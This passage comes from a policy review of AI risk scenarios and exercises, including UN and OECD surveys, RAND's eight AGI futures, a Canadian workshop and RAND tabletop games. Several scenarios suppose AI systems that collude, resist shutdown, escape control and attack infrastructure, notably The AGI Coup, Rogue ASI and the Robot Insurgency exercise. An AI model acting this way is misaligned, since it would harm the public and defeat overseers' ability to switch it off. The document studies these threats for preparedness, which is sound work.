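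Most respondents expected technical change (74 per cent) and adoption (89 per cent) to accelerate, and none expected adoption to slow down. 71 per cent were concerned or very concerned about harms overall. Ratings for particular harms varied more, as this selection shows. "Western" means the UN's group of Western European and other states, which includes the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Türkiye.

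| Harm | Concerned or very concerned | Average, Western | Average, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| State use of AI in armed conflict | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Inequality from control over AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Discrimination | 67% | 3.79 | 3.98 |
| State use that harms individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% | 3.80 | 3.85 |
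| Wrong information in critical fields, such as medicine | Over half | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI | Under half | 2.95 | 3.28 |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | Under half | 3.04 | 2.98 |

The question covered only the period up to late 2025, so the low scores in the last two rows don't show that experts dismissed loss of control as a long-term danger. Among experts who were very concerned about unintended harms, one in six named AI agents as a likely source of surprising or significant effects by 2025.

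Half the respondents had become more concerned in the previous three months, and almost none had become less concerned. A ministry relying on the ranking a year later would therefore have had good reason to repeat the survey.

The envoy's office ran a second survey in August 2024, this time only about benefits. It invited more than 1,000 people and 121 replied, so the results may mostly reflect the views of those most interested. Respondents expected AI to do more for science in richer countries than in poorer ones over the next three years, with average scores of 3.25 and 2.29 out of 5. They expected it to do very little to reduce inequality in either group of countries (1.53 and 1.47).

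### Who answered

The risk survey's respondents were almost evenly split between men and women, and between Western and non-Western nationals. This balance is a strength, but the sample is not representative. Americans made up 21 per cent of respondents. Indian and Chinese nationals together made up about 9 per cent, although their countries have more than a third of the world's people and China is one of the main developers of AI.

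The regional balance of the sample had little effect on the overall level of concern. Western respondents averaged 3.93 out of 5, and the other regions together averaged about 4.04. If Western nationals had made up 15 per cent of the sample instead of half, the overall average would have risen only from 3.98 to about 4.02. But averages varied widely among the other regions, from 3.79 in Asia and the Pacific to 4.26 in Africa.

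The order of the risks depends more on who answered. Western respondents put damage to information first, while the other respondents put AI in armed conflict first. Women ranked discrimination third and men ranked it sixth, so a team that surveyed only men and wrote scenarios about their top three risks would have left it out.

About half the respondents worked in academia and between a quarter and a third in industry. About three quarters claimed expertise in the politics, law or ethics of AI, but only 127 of the 348 had experience training or developing it. Those 127 were slightly less concerned about most of the harms, so a more technical sample would probably have reported slightly less concern. The choice of networks may matter more, because people who already take part in UN discussions about governing AI probably think it needs governing, and the survey can't show how far others would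 disagree.

### What a ranking leaves out

Damage to information integrity ranked as the top concern in the UN survey, but a scenario would also describe how that damage could unfold. In one invented example, fake videos and fake official notices spread for two years, until most people distrust anything they see online. Criminals then use AI to contaminate a city's water supply. The government tells residents to boil their water, but many assume the message is another fake and fall ill.

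If the order is reversed, the attack comes first, while people still believe official messages, and few fall ill. In response, the government sets up an alert service whose messages anyone can verify, so people already have a place to check when the fakes arrive.

In both cases, 78 per cent of the experts surveyed worry about information and 72 per cent about malicious use. These figures don't show that the first harm makes the second worse, or that the alert service is worth far more if it exists before trust collapses. An official can learn this from a story because its author has to decide what happens first and how people react.

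Members of the OECD group noticed similar gaps in their own survey. Some pointed out that it asked much more about AI's impact than its speed, although societies can adapt better to gradual change. Others said that the effects would depend on whether people and institutions learned as they went. The OECD replied that it would do more forecasting of timing and use scenarios more. In 2024 it prepared an experimental exercise with the forecasting company Hypermind to estimate the probabilities of the benefits and risks the group had identified, and to compare the experts' estimates with those of people with good forecasting records. Probabilities would help with timing, but a separate estimate for each risk would not show how the risks affect one another.

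### What consensus does to extreme futures

Average scores hide the most disputed risks. In the OECD survey, some members rated loss of control over AI among the most important risks, while others rated it among the least important. If half of a group scored a risk at 10 and half at 0, its average would be 5, the same as if everyone had scored it at 5. The risk would then miss the top 20 per cent, even though half the experts thought it the most important issue facing governments. The OECD calculated each item's variance, which reveals such splits, but did not use it to choose the items for its two lists of futures.

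Members agreed that the lack of reliable methods for aligning AI with human values was one of the most important risks. In the top ten, this became "misaligned objectives". The blog post illustrates it with a recruitment tool that repeats past discrimination, and mentions "possible catastrophic consequences" at the end. The wording is acceptable both to those who fear catastrophe and to those who don't, but the recruitment tool is the only concrete example it gives planners.

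Some members thought the survey also favoured familiar ideas, since people tend to give more weight to what they already understand. At the June 2024 meeting, several wanted the group to examine what governments should do if AGI arrived by 2027 or sooner. Others thought AGI already got too much attention, and one said that large technology companies often drove the discussion to help raise money. Another proposed studying "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities improve greatly but old faults such as hallucination remain. This was a good suggestion, because scenarios chosen by consensus can leave out mixed outcomes as well as extreme ones.

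One remedy is to publish without requiring unanimous agreement. At the same meeting, the co-chairs and staff proposed keeping formal OECD publications for subjects that needed members' full backing, and using blog posts and working papers for exploratory work. The OECD's 2026 capability paths, which include superintelligence as a variant, came out as a working paper.

The UN advisory body described its report as a "majority consensus" and did not expect any member to endorse every point. The report mentions its most extreme futures only as possible reasons to create an international AI agency. These are the prospect of uncontrollable systems, systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. The report does not explain how any of these might come about or what a government would notice first.

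The advisory body also recommended an international scientific panel that would report annually on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI launched a preliminary report in 2026. According to *AI explained*, an article from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), the panel found that rules were struggling to keep up with AI and warned that the chance to establish effective global governance might not last. This gives governments a reason to hurry, but they would need contrasting scenarios to test their next steps. The advisory body had suggested that the panel could commission research on when the more extreme dangers would justify an agency, and a scenario set would be well suited to that research.

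## RAND's eight futures for AGI and national power

In July 2025, RAND published eight short stories for US policymakers about which countries would come out stronger if someone built AGI. Pavel and colleagues define AGI strictly, as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, but they are more interested in how very capable AI would change relations between states than in the definition.

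### From who builds AI to who gains

RAND had asked a similar question in 2023, when Pavel and colleagues published four futures that differ in who controls AI development. In one, American companies lead with hardly any regulation. In another, fear of catastrophe drives the US government to take over computing power, data centres and talent, much as it ran the Manhattan Project. In "Chinese Surprise", Huawei, Baidu and a Beijing research institute announce a sudden breakthrough. In the most hopeful, governments, companies and universities around the world develop AI together.

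RAND's 2025 scenarios treat who builds AI and who benefits from it as separate factors, because the first doesn't determine the second. They also give chips a much bigger role than the 2023 essay did. In that essay, Pavel and colleagues wrote that AI had no obvious inputs for governments to control, since computing power was widely available. Controls on advanced chips work in some of the 2025 futures and fail in others, which makes the set more useful to an official deciding whether to rely on them.

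For the 2025 report, the team drafted a different set of futures and showed it to 26 specialists in interviews of about an hour. The team then developed the eight futures from that draft, using the interviewees' comments and published research. The interviewers asked which future each person thought most likely and which they would prefer, but Pavel and colleagues published only the main themes of the interviews, not the answers to those two questions. In one draft future, the New Renaissance, people used AGI under strict controls to make a great leap in science. Neither that future nor the 2023 consortium has a clear successor in the final set, which therefore has no future in which rival powers share the technology and both do well.

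### Two ways to build AGI and four results

RAND's 2025 grid sorts futures by how centralised AGI development is (whether one actor leads or several race closely) and by how AGI affects the power of the United States and its adversaries.

| | Strengthens the United States | Strengthens its adversaries | Weakens both | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
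| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Interviewees regularly named centralisation as an important influence on the outcome. If AGI needs enormous computing power, few can build it, but many more could with a method that needed less. Governments can also influence centralisation through export controls, research funding and rules on who may do the research.

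GO-Science combined several causes and then worked out what might follow, whereas RAND combined a cause with a result. Pavel and colleagues conclude that centralisation is perhaps the most crucial factor, but this doesn't follow from their grid, in which each form of development leads to all four results. An official who knew only that one country was far ahead could not tell which of the four results to expect, because that depends on further assumptions, such as whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

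The assumptions discussed after each story are the most useful part of the report. RAND drew on assumption-based planning, a method it published in 1993, in which planners identify the assumptions behind a plan and choose *signposts*, signs that an assumption is failing. The report doesn't list signposts with dates or thresholds, so a ministry would have to write its own.

### The New '90s

In this future, American companies build AGI in an unusually close partnership with their government. The name recalls the decade after the Cold War, when no other state could match American power.

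The scenario starts from the assumption that AI is much better at finding security holes in software than at fixing them. If everyone had such a system, attackers would gain more than defenders. The US government therefore takes direct control of AI development and decides not to let the technology spread widely.

American firms, large and small, build on huge new data centres, while the US government decides who else may use the best systems. Foreign developers produce AGI more than a year later and take years longer to put it to use. Pavel and colleagues suggest this could happen because export controls keep China short of computing power, tight security prevents theft from American labs, or foreign developers fail to find a method that needs fewer chips.

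An invented example shows how AGI could affect military power. Suppose the American system finds 500 unknown flaws in software that both the United States and a rival use. American engineers can start repairing their own networks, while the armed forces keep a list of the flaws to use against the rival. The rival finds the same flaws a year later, when it may already have lost control of its communications. AGI also speeds up research in materials, biology and manufacturing, which brings better weapons as well as economic growth.

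The economic effect depends heavily on how long the lead lasts. If AGI made the American economy grow 3 per cent a year faster for four years and did nothing for anyone else, that economy would end up about 13 per cent larger than without it (1.03⁴ ≈ 1.13). That is a big gain, but hardly enough for dominance on the scale of the 1990s. At 10 per cent a year the gain would be 46 per cent (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46), so the scenario requires either a very large boost or a very long lead.

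*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also questions whether AGI would translate into national power. AGI would have to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and CNAS expects that it sometimes won't. Pavel and colleagues avoid this problem in the New '90s by assuming that the United States is years ahead in both building and using AGI. In discussing another future, they acknowledge that a country that follows quickly might also benefit.

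In the New '90s, RAND also assumes that the United States depends much less on other countries than in the other futures. Elsewhere in the report, RAND points out that the United States doesn't control the chip supply chain alone and needs its allies to deny chips to China. In the New '90s, the government and private companies produce advanced chips on a large scale, but RAND doesn't say how long this takes. If it takes ten years, this future could arrive too late for the lead to matter.

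### Cold War 2

In Cold War 2, the United States and China each try to keep AI research and resources from the other, and both fail. AGI remains so expensive that only large companies and states can build it, and the two countries end up with roughly equivalent systems. Each tries to lock other countries into its own version. Autonomous aircraft, ships and submarines operate around Taiwan and in the South China Sea, where a misjudgement could start a war. Neither government will slow down, and they trust each other too little to cooperate much on safety.

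RAND classes this future as one in which AGI strengthens America's adversaries, although China only catches up with the United States. On an invented scale of national power, the United States might rise from 100 to 130 and China from 75 to 130, which would end America's lead. A country that stayed at 40 might care more about the growing gap between itself and the two powers. Pavel and colleagues considered a separate column for futures in which both powers pull further ahead of the rest of the world, but left it out because such gains tend to favour one side. They covered the idea in the columns for American and adversary gains.

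RAND's own expert evidence also makes parity look less certain. The specialists it consulted in 2023 thought China was highly unlikely to make a major AI breakthrough but might do better at building existing technology into its weapons and industries. Almost all interviewees for the 2025 report ranked China second. CNAS found that AGI was becoming a higher priority in Beijing but did not guide AI work there the way it does in Silicon Valley, and might never do so. China could therefore gain power mainly by using ordinary AI well, a possibility Cold War 2 doesn't explore.

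Pavel and colleagues suggest that openness about AGI development could reduce the danger of misjudgement. They think "Track Two" diplomacy, or talks between experts outside government, could also help.

### The Corked Bottle

In one future, an AI system malfunctions and damages critical infrastructure. Frightened governments agree a treaty that restricts AGI development and lets international monitors check data centres. The United States and China sign, then cheat by continuing to fund the work at a slower pace. Verification is patchy, so each watches the other for an unexplained scientific breakthrough or a sudden change in economic growth. Both also want military uses but can't find an adequate way to test whether the systems are safe.

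RAND defines this column as one in which development stops before AGI exists and so has no effect on geopolitics. But in the story, development only slows, and suspicion about it dominates relations between the two powers. "Restricted" would describe the future better than "halted". No treaty of this kind exists. CNAS reports that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

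Pavel and colleagues call the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating but both would do better if neither cheated. Invented payoffs for one government show how this works:

| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 3 | 1 |
| Cheat | 4 | 2 |

Cheating earns one extra point whatever the rival does, so both cheat and get 2 each instead of 3. But in the story, both governments are also seriously afraid of their own systems. If the risk of an accident lowers a cheating government's payoff by 1.5 points, it gets 2.5 for cheating when its rival complies and 0.5 when its rival cheats, compared with 3 and 1 for complying. It would then keep to the treaty even if it expected its rival to cheat. How well the treaty holds therefore depends partly on whether governments conclude from the accident that secret AGI would endanger them as well as their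 enemies.

The malfunction also has to happen early enough for governments to act, and AGI has to stay difficult to build. If a small group could build it on ordinary computers, inspecting data centres would achieve little.

### The other five futures

*Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads* describes how the United States could gain power without a monopoly on AGI. Developers in America, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, but defence keeps pace with attack, so its spread doesn't upset the military balance. The United States and its allies restrict China's access to chips and data, and they put AGI to use faster. The scenario depends on the allies staying united and on private firms making enough money from AGI to keep investing.

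In *The Wild Frontier*, AGI is cheap and easy to copy. Companies automate jobs, criminals launch sophisticated cyberattacks, and less cautious developers release systems without testing them properly. Governments have to deal with all of this at once and lose power to companies and other groups.

*Authoritarian Advantage* depends on AGI suiting centralised states better than democracies. China uses AGI for surveillance and exports the technology, while unemployment and disinformation weaken the United States. Pavel and colleagues also expect AGI to give autocrats the honest advice that frightened subordinates often withhold. This is doubtful, since a ruler who punishes officials for bad news could also have developers train the AI not to report it.

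In *The AGI Coup*, a few companies rush out systems whose safeguards don't work. The systems cooperate with one another and become too essential to switch off, and people hand them more and more decisions. RAND puts this scenario in the row where one actor leads, although several companies compete in it. Pavel and colleagues don't describe how a coup would happen, so a security official can't use the story to find where someone might have stopped the coup.

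*Mushroom Cloud Computing* begins with an American lead that China fears will become permanent. Denied advanced chips, Beijing considers drastic action, perhaps against Taiwan, where many of the world's advanced chips are made. Pavel and colleagues compare China's position with Japan's before Pearl Harbor. They classify the scenario in their grid as a halt to AI development, but it ends with the danger of war, before any fighting has stopped that development.

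### Five problems for checking a strategy

RAND also has a checklist that can make the futures easier to use. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 March 2025, sets out five problems from a paper Mitre wrote with Joel Predd that February. Mitre proposed using them to judge how well the next US defence strategy dealt with AGI. RAND doesn't match the problems to its futures, but each problem has at least one future that illustrates it well.

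| Problem | Meaning | Futures that illustrate it |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A sudden, decisive capability, such as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to strike back | The New '90s |
| Systemic shifts | Changes in what makes states powerful, such as whether armies find it easier to hide or to detect each other | Coalition of Democracies; Authoritarian Advantage |
| Empowered nonexperts | AI teaches amateurs to make dangerous weapons | The Wild Frontier |
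| Artificial entities | AI acts independently and may resist shutdown | The AGI Coup |
| Instability | A race leads to misjudgement or a pre-emptive attack | Cold War 2; The Corked Bottle; Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In remarks summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre warns that progress on one problem can worsen another. For example, keeping all AGI in a few heavily guarded American data centres would make it harder for amateurs to obtain and might help the United States get a decisive weapon first. But the secrecy could slow adoption by businesses and the armed forces, and Mitre notes that adopting a technology has historically mattered more than inventing it. China might also decide to act before the American lead became permanent.

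Planners can use a checklist to spot neglected dangers, but a story can show them how one danger leads to the next. In a video accompanying the testimony, Mitre also urged the government to prepare plans for specific emergencies, including a loss of control over AI and a surprise Chinese lead. The AGI Coup and Authoritarian Advantage would be reasonable starting points for these plans, once someone added a sequence of events.

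### Timing, allies and a future without AGI

Pavel and colleagues warn that fast development would leave states little time to adapt, but they don't vary the speed of development across the grid or give dates for the futures. Although RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of simulations with policymakers and others, the written futures are only a few paragraphs long and mostly describe outcomes.

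This makes it hard to tell whether some of the eight are alternatives or stages of the same future. CNAS divides the emergence of AGI into four phases: both powers are pursuing it, one is close, one has it, and both have it. Mushroom Cloud Computing fits the phase when one is close, the New '90s when one has it, and Cold War 2 when both do. The New '90s could therefore turn into Cold War 2 after a few years if China caught up. CNAS adds that nobody may notice the change from one phase to the next.

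In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that RAND helped to commission, Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could improve strategic stability. If RAND had included two futures that differed only in the speed of development, officials could have tested her argument.

America's allies appear mainly as partners in controlling chips or as friends annoyed by American protectionism. The scenarios need much more detail on Europe's position. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, consider AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040 or earlier and find that Europe has little leverage over the AI supply chain. RAND's *Is Europe ready for the rise of AGI* puts Europe's share of global AI computing capacity at 5 per cent and its models 6 to 12 months behind the best. In the New '90s scenario,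 a European government would need to know whether it could buy AGI within a month or would have to wait two years and make political concessions.

The scenarios also assume that AGI arrives unless a treaty or war prevents it. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd defend RAND's decision to treat AGI as a credible possibility, arguing that the opposite assumption would leave the United States without ideas if AGI arrived. That is a good reason to study AGI, but not to leave out a scenario in which researchers fail to build it or it costs too much to use. A defence ministry that cancelled conventional equipment to pay for AGI would badly need to plan for that scenario.

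Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that they chose extreme outcomes, that the set is incomplete and that its assumptions may prove false. They interviewed mainly AI experts, so the scenarios may overemphasise technology and reflect those experts' blind spots. They make no specific policy recommendations but conclude that investing in American leadership is a foundation for several of the favourable futures.

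That advice also needs testing in the unfavourable futures. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, American leadership alarms China, and in The AGI Coup, competition leads companies to neglect safety. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy that doesn't depend on winning the race. They want the United States to make its AI infrastructure harder to disrupt and to develop defences against adversaries' AI-enabled forces. This would probably help in Cold War 2 and might make a Chinese attack less tempting in Mushroom Cloud Computing. It would help less in The AGI Coup, where the threat comes from systems that Americans have already put in charge.

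## Scenarios discussed and played out with security officials

Some authors write scenarios for a group to work through in one sitting, whereas readers of RAND's eight futures for AGI never have to choose a policy. In a workshop, such as CIGI's in Ottawa, participants discuss what each future would mean for their country and what the government should do about it. In a *tabletop exercise*, such as those RAND runs, they play ministers or senior officials who receive news of a crisis and have to advise their leader within a time limit.

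| | Ottawa workshop | RAND exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A full day | Two hours |
| What participants receive | A background paper in advance | A briefing on a crisis, then a second one on how it has developed |
| What they decide | Which risks matter and which policies would help | What to recommend to the US president |
| What organisers record | The main points of each discussion | The judgements that decisions hinged on, and the powers and plans that players lacked |

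Organisers can use either format to learn what a particular group worried about, argued over and found missing, but not how likely a crisis is or whether a proposed response would work.

### The Ottawa workshop

Cass-Beggs and da Mota built their scenarios from five levels of AI capability, two levels of human control over AI and three patterns of competition (one, two or many leading developers). They chose five of the 30 possible combinations.

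| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Main threats |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI is barely better than in 2026 but more reliable, and cheap enough for anyone with a phone | Cyberattacks, bioterrorism, autonomous weapons |
| Precarious Precipice | Agents do work that takes experts hours or days, and AGI may be one discovery away | Falling behind rivals by adopting AI too slowly; accidents and loss of human control from adopting it too widely |
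| Hypercompetition | Several companies or states each control a superintelligence | War between them |
| Hyperpower | One company or state controls the only superintelligence | Permanent tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | Nobody can control superintelligence | Human extinction |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota left out AI that roughly matches people, reasoning that developers could run many fast copies of such a system and would reach superintelligence almost at once. If moving from human-level AI to superintelligence took even two years, those years could be a government's best chance to act, and none of the five scenarios covers them. They also assumed that people could control the less capable systems, so none of the scenarios includes fairly ordinary AI agents escaping.

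The workshop's main finding is that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. This finding owes much to the workshop's design, since superintelligence appears in 6 of the 30 combinations but in 3 of the 5 scenarios that participants discussed. The executive summary draws on background literature as well as the discussions, so it isn't clear how much of this conclusion came from the officials.

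The argument for the finding doesn't depend on the workshop. Cass-Beggs and da Mota write that even a 5 per cent chance of AGI or superintelligence in the next five years would make it irresponsible to have no plans. Spread evenly, that is about 1 per cent a year, and governments routinely plan for floods with a 1 per cent annual chance. The comparison supports making plans, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on them, because nobody knows which precautions would work against a superintelligence, whereas flood planners know what damage water does and can estimate what a wall would cost.

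### What the Ottawa groups discussed

The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Readers therefore can't tell whether a remark came from an intelligence officer or an AI company's representative.

In the discussion of AI Stall, participants thought that security would change greatly even if AI stopped improving, because criminals and hostile states would keep finding new uses for existing AI. They also expected job losses to cause unrest at a time when AI made it easier for one angry person to do serious harm. In Precarious Precipice, some feared that people would forget how to do work they had handed to machines, including work on infrastructure and supply chains.

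The organisers divided Hypercompetition and Hyperpower by who controlled the AI. Some participants expected that if companies controlled it, governments would nationalise them once they understood what the companies had. When the United States and China were in control, participants talked about a new cold war in which either side might attack because it had misjudged the other's strength.

The two discussions of a single superintelligence differed. Participants considering an American one saw possible benefits and serious dangers, above all a nuclear attack by a rival that wanted to act before it fell too far behind. Participants considering a Chinese one identified no benefits, and one called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". Some of the difference is reasonable, since Canada is an American ally and China is an authoritarian state. But when someone asked what would happen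 if American politics changed the alliance, the pragmatic answer was to hope to be on Washington's good side. A Canadian official could learn more from that exchange than from the list of dangers, because it suggests that participants had no plan for depending on a less friendly ally.

In the Rogue ASI scenario, participants considered destroying the world's electronics with electromagnetic pulses, and recognised that this would cause mass starvation. They preferred prevention through international agreements, backed by stockpiles and systems that work without computers. One participant compared these preparations to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams, because they would be useful in many other disasters.

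In the closing session, one participant observed that the riskiest scenarios were those where the fewest people controlled superintelligence. Spreading control more widely would reduce the danger of tyranny but could make misuse easier. The report recommends both strong checks on concentrated power and limits on the spread of dangerous systems, but leaves open how a government should trade one off against the other.

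Cass-Beggs and da Mota separate their "no regrets" measures from "necessary bets", each of which matters mainly in one scenario. They want governments to start on both as soon as possible and call the cost relatively modest. This is too optimistic. The bets include removing regulations that slow AI adoption, in case AI stalls, and setting international limits on overall adoption, in case it doesn't. A government could prepare both policies, but carrying them out together would be difficult. Another bet, an enforceable worldwide halt to superintelligence, would also cost those trying to build it a great deal.

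### A cyberattack with no known author

RAND's exercises put participants under more pressure to choose. They use "The Day After", a format that long predates modern AI. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, researchers first used the format to study nuclear proliferation, then ran a fictional conflict with Iran six times in 1995 to explore attacks on information systems.

The AI version has 10 to 16 players. They act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Each player represents a department's interests but doesn't have to imitate the person who runs it. An expert briefs the group on a crisis set 12 to 18 months away, and the group discusses what to do and makes a recommendation. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and the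 group reconsiders its earlier advice and makes another recommendation.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one such crisis, held over two months starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators establish that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

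Most of the players were analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

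Only the fourth group consisted entirely of current and former officials, and the third included only one official. Smith and colleagues pooled the results of all four runs instead of comparing these two groups, which could have shown whether government experience changed the advice. The pooled results mostly reflect the views of analysts, which limits what they show about how officials would act.

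The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they would consider it an act of war and want to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, the players might want China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI had caused it, they would want to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They didn't think the United States could mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

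Some invented losses, where lower is better, show what this dilemma means for a decision:

| | China did it | A rogue AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 20 | 100 |
| Work with China | 80 | 20 |
| Strengthen defences and wait | 40 | 40 |

With these numbers, mobilising is the best choice only if the officials are more than 75 per cent sure that China is responsible. Working with China is best if they put the chance below about 33 per cent, and strengthening defences while waiting is best in between. Investigators can therefore change the decision without being certain, for example by finding evidence that lowers the estimate from 50 to 20 per cent. The players found several defensive steps that made sense whoever was to blame, including protecting military communications, isolating data centres that might be infected and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

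The scenario withheld the culprit, and the organisers asked players to discuss who it was, so Smith and colleagues' finding that attribution is a leading need was almost guaranteed. The more informative result is that the responses to different culprits would interfere with each other.

### The missing plans

The players also said what they would have liked the government to have ready.

| What players wanted | Runs in which it came up |
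|---|---|
| Fast analysis of AI-enabled attacks and who is behind them | All four |
| A way to shut down selected machines and control systems | All four |
| Means of counterattacking a rogue AI | All four |
| Backups for critical infrastructure | All four |
| International cooperation against a rogue AI, including with China | All four |
| Plans for what to tell the public | Two |
| Communications that a rogue AI hasn't compromised | One |

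The number of runs in which a point came up is a poor guide to its importance. Only one group pointed out that the rogue AI would probably have compromised telecommunications, yet every group recommended large-scale coordination with companies and other countries. Most of the other plans would fail without a safe way to talk to them.

A simple shutdown order can turn out to be impractical. Players wanted to switch off the riskiest machines without paralysing the country, but they didn't know which machines those were or whether anyone could switch them off. Private companies own many of them, and some of the manufacturers are abroad. A switch that works over a network might fail once an attacker controls the network, so some players wanted physical switches. Others raised concerns about security and civil rights if every connected product had one.

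The two groups that discussed the public's role disagreed about what to ask of civilians. Some players thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous robots and vehicles. Others replied that crowds could wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery. A ministry would want to settle this before a crisis, because it could not easily stop people once it had told them to destroy machines.

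### Other crises

RAND has published results from other exercises in the same two-turn format. The players' main concerns followed the facts they were given.

| Exercise | Runs | First turn | Second turn or further development | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Unexplained cyberattack | Rogue AI agents turn out to be responsible | Who did it |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months | An American company says it has AGI and asks for government support | Whether the claims are true and how much being first matters |
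| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic | States and other groups race to get similar weapons | Detecting outbreaks early |

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players split most clearly over values. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those who worried most about safety would give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players' positions also depended a good deal on what they thought AGI was. Those who believed the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage thought there was little time, and favoured measures so aggressive that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures.

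The company in this exercise has an obvious interest in having its claim believed. If the claim were false and a government accepted it unchecked, that government could waste public money and provoke China needlessly. Players wanted the US government to be able to check such claims quickly. They also often favoured more investment and looser energy rules for AI companies, and suggested giving them access to sensitive or even classified data, though a government would be wise to check the claim first.

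*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest of the three exercises, which involved 119 people. Players disagreed about whether AI transforms biological threats or merely adds to them, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them. The highest priority was better surveillance for outbreaks, which would also help against natural diseases, so a government could justify it without settling either question.

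In 2026, RAND Europe, the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, ran a European series of three sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a crisis over FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model that criminals use for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight competitor with few safeguards appears.

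This is a clever design. Ministers can put pressure on the developer in the first turn but not in the second, although the AI is no more capable than before, so they have to drop any part of their plan that relied on the developer's help. By contrast, the second turn of Robot Insurgency both reveals who is responsible and increases the threat, which makes it harder to tell what changed the players' minds.

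### What repeated runs can establish

By October 2025, RAND had run nine AGI scenarios 52 times, with more than 1,400 hours of play, according to Girven. At two hours a run, that is about 13 players each time. Repeating a scenario reduces the influence of any one forceful player. If a concern came up in half of such groups, it would come up in all four Robot Insurgency runs only about 6 per cent of the time, so the concerns that every group raised in that exercise are probably common among the kinds of people RAND invites.

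RAND's exercise doesn't show that other people would raise the same points. RAND chose guests for their knowledge of AI or national security, partly on the recommendation of its own experts, and included people who had expressed interest in AI. Power-company engineers might have found different gaps in the plan to shut down the grid. RAND's funders for this work include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long supported efforts to prevent AI catastrophes, although RAND says that donors don't influence its findings.

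Girven answers doubts about prediction by saying that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". This is a good answer when the exercise is meant to find gaps in planning. If one player asks how ministers would communicate over a compromised network, the question is useful even if 49 others never thought of it and the crisis never happens. But someone still has to check that the gap is real, because a plan may exist in a department that sent nobody, or an official may know of a secret plan and not mention it in front of outside analysts.

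RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* claims that the games can also test strategies. The published runs of Robot Insurgency hardly test them, because the organisers wrote both turns in advance. In the second turn, the AI agents spread through the world's networks whether the players had shut down half the country's machines or done nothing, so no group learned whether its advice would have worked.

Agreement between different exercises is more persuasive. Players facing the cyberattack and players facing the claims about AGI both wanted the government to be able to assess advanced AI quickly, and both expected to need help from the companies that build it. In Ottawa, people discussing quite different scenarios asked for international monitoring of AI capabilities, with agreed measurements and responses planned for when a system crosses a threshold. The subject came up with and without an attack,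 and in two countries, so a single opening briefing can't explain the agreement.

RAND could get much stronger evidence by changing one fact at a time. Smith and colleagues suggest future runs in which players can identify the attacker quickly. If RAND randomly assigned people to groups with and without that ability, it could see whether faster attribution leads to agreement. Groups might still split over China after learning that a rogue AI was responsible, in which case funding faster investigations would not solve the problem as players expected.

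## Scenarios with alternative endings for European policymakers

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn et al., 2025), from the Brussels think tank CFG, describes five ways AI could develop from mid-2025 and gives each one two endings for readers to compare. RAND's exercises, by contrast, follow a fixed script.

### Five stories and ten endings

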